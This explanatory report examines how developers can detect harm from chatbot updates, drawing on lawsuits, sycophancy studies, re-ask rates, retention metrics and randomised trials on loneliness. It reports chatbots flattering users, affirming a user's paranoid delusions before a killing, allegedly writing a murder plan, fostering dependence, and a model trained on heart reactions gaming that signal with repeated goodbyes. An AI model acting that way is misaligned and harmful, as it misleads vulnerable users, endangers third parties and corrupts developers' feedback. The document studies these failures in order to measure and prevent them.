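Police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Adams, and then himself in early August 2025. The two lived together in Greenwich, Connecticut. Officials ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide, according to The American Bazaar. Soelberg had posted several hours of videos on YouTube of his ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot assures him that he is sane, agrees that others are plotting against him and says he was chosen for a divine mission. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) point out in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that the public chats do not show him discussing killing his mother or himself.

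Her estate sued OpenAI, its partner Microsoft and Sam Altman on 11 December 2025. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) describes it as the first case against an AI company to allege harm to a third party. The estate's lawyers make several claims that go beyond the established facts:

- ChatGPT told Soelberg that his mother was spying on him and that he could trust nobody except the chatbot.
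- It never suggested that he speak to a mental health professional.
- When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it loosened safety rules and instructed the chatbot not to challenge false premises.

If the lawyers can prove the last claim, the case would involve a regression as well as a harmful product. They would still have to show that the change contributed to the killing. Soelberg's mental health had worsened after a divorce in 2018, and he struggled with alcohol in the years that followed, according to his own estate's complaint, described in Legal Newsline's *Murderer's estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*. The estate nevertheless alleges that the deaths would not have happened without his "relationship" with ChatGPT.

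When Adams's estate sued, OpenAI expressed sympathy and promised to review the filings, as it had with the suits filed that November, but it did not address the merits of the allegations. It also said that it was training ChatGPT to recognise distress and calm those conversations, and that it had begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models.

The two estates' cases are proceeding separately. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the Adams suit with other state cases against OpenAI. The Soelberg estate's case is in federal court and concerns his suicide. Adams's lawyers say OpenAI has refused to give them the full chats, and Soelberg's estate has been seeking transcripts from the days before the killing. Those transcripts could show whether his mother came up and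 how ChatGPT responded.

Nobody has published any ratings Soelberg gave. He and the chatbot professed love for each other, so he seems unlikely to have given it a thumbs down. His relatives could see that he was becoming isolated and paranoid, but did not know how much he relied on ChatGPT or what he discussed with it, according to Storyboard18's *US lawsuit links ChatGPT to fatal shooting, sparks debate on AI accountability*. His son found the videos only after the deaths. A complaint form for relatives would probably not have helped, because nobody in the family knew there was anything to complain about. OpenAI might have found these chats if it had searched for signs of paranoia about a particular person.

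Like Adams's case, a suit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* concerns a user's relative. It alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a plan for murdering him.

### Advice about ordinary quarrels

Killings are rare, but many people ask chatbots about arguments with friends, partners and relatives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots' answers affect a user's willingness to repair the relationship.

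The researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human figure is 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts, so the comparison exaggerates the usual gap between people and chatbots. Still, the models often approved of behaviour that the community condemned.

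The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that said they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages.

The chatbot in the third experiment was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (wording from the preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

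Afterwards, participants rated the quality of the answers and how right they themselves had been in the dispute. They also rated how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make the situation better and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged those three ratings to measure willingness to make amends. The table gives the difference between the approving and disapproving versions on seven-point scales.

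| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the answers | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 0.64 higher | 2.07 higher | 1.34 lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 0.90 higher | 1.55 higher | 1.04 lower |
| Participant's own conflict | 800 | 0.46 higher | 1.03 higher | 0.49 lower |

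Each time, participants gave better ratings to the answers that left them less willing to make amends, and said they were more likely to consult the same source again. When they wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received approving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproving ones. This may be partly because the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

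The smaller effect in the third experiment is probably the better guide to ordinary use, since participants knew the people involved and remembered what had happened. But unlike in the imagined disputes, nobody had judged who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some participants may have owed no apology. The researchers measured what participants intended to do and did not contact the other people involved, and a person who says "I should apologise" may never do it.

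### Comparing sycophancy with a neutral chatbot

Another experiment suggests that sycophancy itself may have had less to do with these results than it seems. The experiment, a supplement to *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot had not made participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and Lee also worked on this study.

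The comparison chatbot may explain much of the disagreement. Cheng and Lee's earlier team compared approval with condemnation, so their result combines two effects:

approving − disapproving = (approving − neutral) + (neutral − disapproving)

The first bracket is the effect of approval, and the second is the effect of not being criticised. If criticism makes people more apologetic, the total could be large even though approval has little effect. The supplementary experiment tested only the effect of approval.

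Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, explaining that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. If so, neutral and sycophantic chatbots might have similar effects, because both leave users feeling they did nothing wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a second model remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers, but users may still take a lack of criticism as agreement.

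The two teams also asked about different things, so both results could be true of the same person. After a chat, a woman may blame her friend no more than before but feel less need to apologize.

Ibrahim and colleagues' supplementary experiment is good evidence against a large effect on blame after one chat, but it was too small to rule out a small one. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, willingness to make amends fell by about 0.26 standard deviations. If Ibrahim and colleagues divided their participants equally between two chatbots, they would almost certainly have detected an effect that large. If approval accounted for only half of that fall, they would have had just over an even chance of detecting its effect.

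Which comparison is relevant to a developer depends on what an update changes. If the old version gave balanced answers and the new one flatters, the neutral comparison is closer. If the old version told users when they were in the wrong and the new one doesn't, the comparison with a disapproving chatbot is closer. Such an update could make users less likely to apologize to the people they argued with, and the users who owed those apologies would probably rate it higher.

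### How people outside the chat can report harm

Complaint forms have to work for people who have no account and have never seen the conversation. They may have only a picture, a threatening message or the name of an ex-partner, so the developer has to search its own records to find the chat.

Without a clear process for complaints, the developer and the person complaining may disagree about when the developer was told. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. A judge said the account would stay blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her legal team the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge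 Says*. A complaint form that sends a dated receipt would at least prevent arguments about when a complaint arrived.

**Takedown requests** let victims ask a platform to remove an image, but only after they have found it. Removal can also be slow or incomplete. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January, and that removed posts could still be reached through a direct link. A developer could count requests each week and check whether they rise after an update. But news coverage also encourages people to search for images of themselves, so a rise may reflect the coverage as well as new harm.

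Regulators can demand records that victims can't obtain, and they can restrict a service. They moved within days in the Grok case, when anyone could see the images and how quickly they were spreading. They are unlikely to hear about a sister who lost contact with her brother after he consulted a chatbot. Requiring companies to report incidents would make regulators less dependent on complaints, but only for harms that the companies detect.

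Researchers can find harm that nobody has complained about, if they can get the data. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual images made without consent. Musk also sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X for an earlier study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

**Surveys of the public** can reach people who never complain. They could ask respondents whether anyone had used a chatbot to make a sexual picture of them or write them an abusive message. Surveys must be very large to detect changes in rare harms. If the share of people affected in a month rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Respondents also can't report what they don't know, so Adams could not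 have told a survey what ChatGPT was saying about her.

These reports are harder to link to an update than reports from users, because the people whom users harm do not belong to either group in an A/B test. A developer could instead release an update in some regions before others and compare complaints between them, but images and messages cross borders, so the update may also lead to complaints in regions that do not have it yet.

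To study advice about quarrels, researchers could recruit pairs of friends or partners and give one member of each pair access to one of two versions of the chatbot. A week later, they would ask the other member whether they had received an apology and whether the quarrel was over. They would need about 240 pairs per version for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, and about 960 per version for an effect half that size. They might need more in practice, because some people who intend to apologise never do, which would reduce the difference in what the other members report.

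## Users who come back with the same problem

Developers can also look for harm in the chat logs they already have. If an answer fails, the user may return a few days later and ask again, and the logs will contain both conversations. Developers can learn little about harm to other people this way, but they can find out what happened after a chat without surveying users.

### Traces of failed help

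When a chatbot fails to help someone, the failure can show up later in several ways. A man who asked how to claim a refund for a cancelled train asks again in different words. A programmer pastes in an error message produced by a command the chatbot gave her earlier. A student returns to tell the chatbot that it got the exam board's rule wrong. Some users just leave, and the only sign is that they start no more conversations.

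Anyone who reads one session at a time will miss much of this, as METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) illustrates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It had a language model judge which tasks had succeeded, counting "try again" or a request to undo the work as failure, and moving to a new topic without complaint as success. METR found that the model also tended to count a task as a success when someone quit. Because the model processed each transcript separately, it couldn't detect when someone later undid the work or retried it in a new session.

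### How to calculate a re-ask rate

The *re-ask rate* is the share of users who return within a set time with the same unsolved problem. To calculate it, a developer first links each person's sessions. Accounts make this fairly easy, but some people share an account or chat without logging in. Anthropic cannot reliably group requests into sessions when they arrive through its API, which other companies' software uses to reach Claude. Linking sessions also reduces privacy, because the developer must keep a history of each person's problems.

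The developer can then use a language model to compare a user's sessions and decide whether two concern the same problem, and whether the second shows that the first answer failed. For example, someone who asks how to renew her own passport in March and her son's in May has not come back with the same problem. The model must also be able to answer that no sessions match. In guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question forces it to name one.

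Matching errors make regressions harder to detect. Suppose 5% of users really do return with an unsolved problem. The model catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else, so the measured rate is

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 6.85%

If an update raises the true rate to 6%, the measured rate rises to only 7.62%. The developer would need about 17,800 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With perfect matching, about 8,200 would be enough.

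How long to watch for a repeat question depends on the problem. A week may be enough for a coding error, which the programmer meets as soon as she runs the code. If a refund takes ten working days, the customer won't ask again until it fails to arrive, so the window has to be longer. But a very long window picks up more unrelated questions that happen to look alike. Each user also has to be tracked for the full window after first asking, because someone who first asks on the last day of a test has no time to come back before it ends.

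Finally, the developer compares versions in an A/B test. It keeps each user on one version for the whole period, because a user who switched partway through could complain to the new version about the old version's advice. It considers only problems that the user first raises after the test begins, then divides the number of users who return with an unsolved problem by the number who asked for help.

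### Klarna's customer-service assistant

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later. In February 2024 it announced the first month's results of a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's *Klarna* lists them:

- The assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats.
- Its customer satisfaction score was on par with that of human agents.
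- Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, which the company attributed to more accurate handling.
- Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before.

If these figures are right, repeat inquiries showed an advantage of the chatbot that satisfaction scores missed. But OpenAI does not explain what counted as a repeat inquiry, how long Klarna waited for one or which groups it compared. A 25% drop could be a fall from 20% to 15% or from 4% to 3%. CX Network's *Klarna closer to IPO as AI and automation boost pays off* treats the 25% figure as a sign of strong "first contact resolution", the call-centre term for solving a problem the first time a customer gets in touch.

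There is no indication that Klarna randomly assigned customers to the chatbot or to a person. If the chatbot got the simpler questions, its customers would have returned less often even with answers no better than the staff's. TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* raises the possibility that the decline was partly due to customers' reluctance as well as better answers. Klarna still had several thousand human agents, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*. It is unclear whether a customer who gave up on the chatbot and then reached one of these agents counted as a repeat inquiry.

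In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised customer service and that the result was "lower quality". He now wanted to invest in human support. Klarna's spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was hiring freelance agents but was "very much still AI-first".

The change was limited. Klarna was testing a group of remote workers who could log in when they wanted, and Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents it outsourced, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He did not propose replacing the chatbot. The pilot had only two agents at the time, according to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*. That September, Siemiatkowski told Reuters that Klarna had "over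 indexed" on using AI to cut costs and had spent six months correcting course (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025).

These remarks show that the head of the company was unhappy with the quality of service about a year after the favourable first-month results, though none of them withdraws the 25% figure or gives a newer one. The early results may have been accurate for simple questions, or for the first month only.

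The independent evidence concerns Klarna's costs. Fintech Takes examined the company's filing for its US share sale, which put customer service and operations costs at $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. More than half of that fall came before the assistant's launch, so AI may account for less of the savings than Klarna claimed. Costs don't show whether customers got their problems solved, and nobody outside Klarna seems to have published a count of repeat inquiries.

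The online bank Lunar makes a similar claim for its chatbot. In Realtid's *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*, its technology chief says that 80% of customer sessions end without a human, and that 70% of those get the top satisfaction score, a larger share than when people handled every session. But a session can end without a human because the chatbot solved the problem or because the customer gave up. The comparison is also uneven because the chatbot's score leaves out the customers it passed to staff, who were presumably among the hardest to help.

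### How the rate can fall while failures rise

The re-ask rate depends on how many users the chatbot fails and how many of those try again. If f is the share of users whose problem remains unsolved and r is the share of those users who come back with it, the re-ask rate is

R = f × r

Suppose a shop updates its chatbot. The new version fails more customers and is more tiresome to argue with, so fewer of them try again. The numbers below are invented, not an estimate for Klarna.

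| Per 10,000 customers with a problem | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Problem unsolved after the first chat | 3,000 | 3,750 |
| Share of those who ask again | 50% | 30% |
| Customers who ask again | 1,500 | 1,125 |
| Customers who give up | 1,500 | 2,625 |

The re-ask rate falls from 15% to 11.25%, so the shop could truthfully announce a 25% drop in repeat inquiries even though the number of failures has risen by 25%.

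To find the missing failures, the shop has to look at the customers who didn't return. Under the old version, 17.6% of these customers still have an unsolved problem (1,500 of 8,500), compared with 29.6% under the new one (2,625 of 8,875). If the shop contacted a random sample of these customers, about 200 replies per version would probably be enough to detect the gap, provided that those with unsolved problems were no less likely to reply. It could also check its records for refunds it never paid, or for customers who gave up on the chatbot and called.

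### Hearts and retention at Meta

A developer can avoid matching topics by measuring *retention*, which counts everyone who comes back for any reason. Han and colleagues used it to help choose the heart emoji as the signal for their training experiment at Meta. They counted users as retained if they were active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI, then checked whether feedback on the first day predicted retention. They adjusted for how many prompts each user had sent that day and how often they had generated images.

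A ten-percentage-point rise in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 8% higher odds would raise a retention rate of 30% to about 31.6%.

Ten points is a very large change for such a rare signal. Even the version that Meta trained hardest for hearts raised the share of messages that got a heart by only 0.028 points. If the ratio means hearts per message, and if more hearts caused more people to stay, that increase would raise a 30% retention rate by less than 0.005 points. The link may not be causal, since people who like a chatbot on the first day probably click more hearts and also come back more often. The paper reports A/B results for hearts but not for retention.

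Han and colleagues warn that their heart predictor, used alone, would give too much weight to a positive tone. They recommend combining it with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety, and their own test shows why. Users often give a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version trained hardest for hearts used the word in 2.8% of messages, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when the user's request was unclear.

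Retention avoids some of these problems, because a chatbot that keeps ending conversations too early may eventually lose its users. But retention combines all users, so it can rise while some of them are being harmed. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 new users return in the second week. Then an update makes the chatbot's advice worse. This drives away 20 of them, but 50 others who would have left become attached to the chatbot and keep talking to it, so retention rises from 30% to 33%.

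A poor answer can also bring people back. A tenant who gets a good letter to his landlord on the first day may not need to return in the second week, while one who gets a vague letter may need three more attempts. Tracking returns for longer doesn't solve this, since a dependent user may still be coming back after six months. OpenAI's HH version did well on daily returns, and dependence may have been one reason. In Meta's test, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a developer would have the most reason to check whether returning users are well.

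### Claude Code before and after a model release

A developer can estimate how much work people get done instead of counting returns. METR did this in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot that let METR and two other outside research groups run their own studies of Claude usage. METR received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations in April and May, a period Anthropic chose because it included the release of a new Claude model. The users were on consumer plans and had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

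Claude read the conversations and answered METR's questions about each one, and METR saw only the combined answers. METR compared how long each task took with different Claude models to Claude's estimate of how long it would have taken without AI. Early results suggest newer models save users considerably more time than older ones. Anthropic does not name the new model or say how large the gain is. METR's *Notes*, a list of its rougher research updates, included no write-up of the pilot as of mid-November 2026.

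METR has some reason to trust the time estimates because they correlated with developers' actual times in one of its earlier studies. But the before-and-after comparison had no random assignment. People may bring harder tasks to a better model, and the first users to switch may be more skilled. Anthropic also draws a new random sample for each study and does not yet support research that follows the same users, so METR could not see who came back with an unsolved problem.

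A failed session can look productive. Suppose a task would take two hours without AI, and the old model finishes it in one 30-minute session, a speedup of 120/30 = 4. The new model also appears to finish in 30 minutes, but its code doesn't work, and the programmer returns the next day for another 30-minute session. The true speedup is now 120/60 = 2. A judge that reads the two sessions separately and mistakes both for successes will credit the model with two hours of work for each, giving 240/60 = 4, the same as for the old model.

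Leaving out time spent outside the chat causes a similar error. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, which relied on the same kind of estimate, acknowledges that it could not count the time people spent checking Claude's work. If an update made Claude's code take longer to check, this method would overstate the time saved.

### Telling one kind of return from another

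Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula on Monday and asks about the same spreadsheet on Thursday. Her return alone doesn't show whether the chatbot helped her.

| Why she returned | What she might write on Thursday | What else would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula failed | She pastes in the error it produced | The spreadsheet still gives the wrong total |
| The formula worked | She asks for a version for another sheet | She is still using the first formula |
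| She has come to depend on the chatbot | She asks it to confirm a total she has already checked | She says she can't finish the accounts without it, or has tried to use it less and failed |

The text of the second session often shows whether the first answer failed. When it doesn't, the developer needs evidence of the outcome, such as whether the refund arrived or the program ran. In research on Claude Code, Anthropic counted a session as successful if there was verifiable evidence, such as code that passed its tests or that the user had committed (saved to the project's history). Passing tests is not conclusive, since METR found in its *Notes* that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes that recent AI agents wrote for a standard set of coding problems. The developer could also check whether the code was still in the project a month later, if the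 user allowed it.

Dependence is harder to recognise, partly because a dependent user can look like either of the others. A program that matched topics might have recorded Allan Brooks's repeated requests for reassurance as a long series of failed answers, while he would have counted as a loyal customer in a retention figure. A developer may find grounds for concern in how often someone returns, at what hours and for what kind of reassurance. To learn whether the person has stopped seeing friends or can no longer make decisions alone, it would have to ask them, as researchers do with questionnaires in trials lasting several weeks.

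## Randomised trials that follow chatbot users for weeks

If a survey finds that heavy chatbot users are lonely, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have turned to the chatbot. A *randomised trial*, which assigns people to conditions by chance, can help separate these explanations. Several teams have run such trials with chatbots, lasting from five days to six months. Some teams asked people both what they thought of each conversation and how their lives were going, which lets researchers check whether the two sets of answers agree.

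### Heavy use and random assignment

In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

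The assigned conditions made no significant difference to these outcomes. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot had worse outcomes at the end, but the researchers did not assign usage time, so it may not be the cause. For example, someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more and also feel lonelier by the end.

Participants were on average less lonely after the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so this could be due to the chatbot, the time of year, or people joining at a low point and recovering anyway.

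The trial could also have missed modest differences between the conditions. Researchers usually express such differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. With about 327 people using each mode, a simple comparison of two modes would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

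### Session ratings of warm and flattering chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the chatbot's behaviour much more precisely. They trained a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that can be added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Adding theirs to an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, made it seek a relationship with the user by expressing feelings, claiming life experience and taking a personal interest, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They made five versions, from coldest to warmest, with the unaltered model in the middle.

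In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later. Completion rates were 89% in the first group and 87% in the second.

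After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. An A/B test based on first sessions would have measured warmth's appeal at its peak. A month of ratings would still have favoured the warm versions, but by less.

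Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery appealed to users for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot agreed with users, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one offered counterarguments.

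People consistently found conversations with the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than those with either of the others. They also felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on its advice. Over the three weeks they felt increasingly understood, even though the chatbot kept no record of earlier sessions.

In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without being told which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised the objectivity of its advice. A developer who released whichever of the three these users preferred would have released the sycophantic version.

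### Attachment, well-being and relationships after several weeks

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions left people more attached. On 100-point scales, people who used them felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. The sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, they came to feel less understood by the chatbot.

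The team found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and treats this as an early sign of dependence. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one. The estimate is fragile because it would only just reach the usual 5% significance level in a two-sided test. The pattern also falls well short of a diagnosis of addiction.

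Warm versions improved people's mood right after a chat by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, though this effect faded too. At the end of the month, users of warm and cold versions had practically identical scores on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.05 worse to 0.05 better). Loneliness and social connection did not clearly differ either.

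This result is much more informative than the lack of significant effects in the MIT and OpenAI trial, because the narrow interval rules out all but very small average effects of warmth over a month. It does not show whether daily chatbot use is good or bad for people, since users of both the warm and cold versions talked to a chatbot every weekday. The team compared these users with people who had only one conversation, but it had not assigned people to those two groups at random.

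Ibrahim and colleagues did find that participants with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social contact, though they spent about as much time with other people. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They had also become nearly as willing to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

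The researchers suggest that people were less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did. This is plausible but tentative, because they randomised the chatbot's style, not the feeling of being understood. The finding itself also needs repeating, because they had planned to measure social satisfaction only as an exploratory outcome. If the four groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two groups had roughly a 74% chance of detecting an effect this large. When a trial can only just detect an effect, a significant result tends to overestimate it.

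The most recent of these trials, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), examined personalised chatbots. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third's received neither. People's views of how close, competent and useful the chatbot was changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it was personalised. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and responded to advice.

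Five days is long enough to form an impression of a chatbot but probably too short for a friendship or marriage to change much. The trial also removed anyone who missed a session, leaving 992 people with five conversations each (4,960 in total). If one version had driven people away, the comparison would have excluded the users who disliked it most.

### Daily personal conversations and loneliness

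None of the results above shows whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, tested this directly. They asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants, half in each group.

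The people asked to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time with friends and family in person. Yet they rated their conversations as pleasant, so a developer who asked only about the conversations would have thought the month was a success.

A trial of this size can detect an average effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations, so the rise in loneliness could be statistically clear but small. Its cause is also uncertain. The control group had no daily task, so the harm might have come from dwelling on personal problems every day. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". Kirk and colleagues' trial fits this explanation, since people who discussed personal matters for a month ended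 with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). Both groups used the same chatbots, so the topic must have made the difference.

In a smaller trial, *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student or keeping a journal. The chatbot reduced negative mood, but only the students who texted another person were less lonely at the end, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy when talking to a person, so part of the benefit may come from supporting someone else.

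Earlier experiments were more favourable to chatbots. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes a series in which people felt significantly less lonely after 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, a benefit about as large as that of talking to a person. The benefit was similar when people had such a chat every day for a week. If people reported their loneliness soon after each chat, these results may reflect the kind of brief relief that UBC students felt, which might not reduce loneliness in the long run.

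### Benefits that remain after people stop using an app

Some AI products seem to help people for months. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) randomly gave half of 1,964 Mexican women with psychological distress free access to an app, Mindsurf. The app combines a chatbot, a mood diary and guided exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The researchers surveyed the women after one, two and six months. Over that period, the women with access had better mental health than the control group, by 0.29 standard deviations. They also slept better and missed less work.

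Over the same period, the share of women with access who used the app fell from 82% in the first week to 36% at two months and fewer than 10% at six months. Their total use averaged 242 minutes. In a second experiment within the trial, the researchers gave some women access for six months instead of three. This raised use by 39% but brought no additional benefit. Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned useful habits early and kept them up without the app.

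A developer who judged Mindsurf by retention would probably have considered it a failure. Ratings would also have missed much of the benefit, because a woman who sleeps better in the fifth month has no chat open where she could report it. An update that taught the same habits in half the time could lower usage further while helping people just as much. In-session feedback therefore misses delayed benefits as well as delayed harms, and a company that relies on it may drop good changes as well as release bad ones.

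*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week trial of an app called Flourish on 486 American students, with a control group that had to wait for access. The app's chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting a friend. At six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group (by 0.33 standard deviations), and their loneliness had fallen faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not clearly change.

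The evidence for Flourish is weaker than the evidence for Mindsurf. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and another advises it and owns shares. Several of the improvements only just reached statistical significance. Judging by the published statistics, about 348 students appear to have answered the mood questions at six weeks, which would mean that more than a quarter were missing.

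### Why the results differ

The French trial and the app trials seem to contradict each other, but they gave different products to different people.

| Trial | Product | Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | Any AI tool, for a personal talk every day | Usual behaviour | French adults | More loneliness and lower life satisfaction |
| UBC News | Supportive chatbot | Texting a student, or a journal | New university students | Better mood, but no fall in loneliness |
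| Angelucci and colleagues | App based on therapy techniques | No app | Distressed Mexican women | Better mental health over six months |
| Cachia and colleagues | App that suggests activities | Waiting list | American students | Small gains in mood and social well-being |

The product is probably the most important difference. Both apps encourage people to do things away from the screen, and Angelucci and colleagues estimate that better sleep and healthier behaviour account for up to half of Mindsurf's effect. The French participants were asked only to talk. Time spent is a less likely explanation, since participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked to their chatbots for 100 to 200 minutes in total, not much less than the average for Mindsurf.

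The participants' circumstances also matter. The Mexican women were in distress, had limited access to care and had responded to an advertisement about emotional well-being, so they had much to gain. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan that Fréget and colleagues wrote before their trial, describes a representative sample of the French population. Many of them may have had little need for a daily talk with a chatbot, and it may have replaced something they enjoyed more.

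The control groups in the app trials may make the benefits look somewhat larger than they are. People who receive an app know they are getting help, and may report feeling better for that reason alone. The French participants also knew which group they were in, and those who already distrusted AI may have been more willing to report that it made them feel worse. A fair comparison would give people from the same population a general chatbot, a well-being app or an equally demanding task without AI.

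### How to test a new version against the old one

These trials compare styles of chatbot, or a chatbot with none. To find out whether a particular update is a regression, a developer would have to compare the new version with the one it replaces. It could extend an ordinary A/B test as follows:

1. Choose one or two main outcomes before the trial starts, such as loneliness or symptoms of depression, and decide how large a worsening would block the update.
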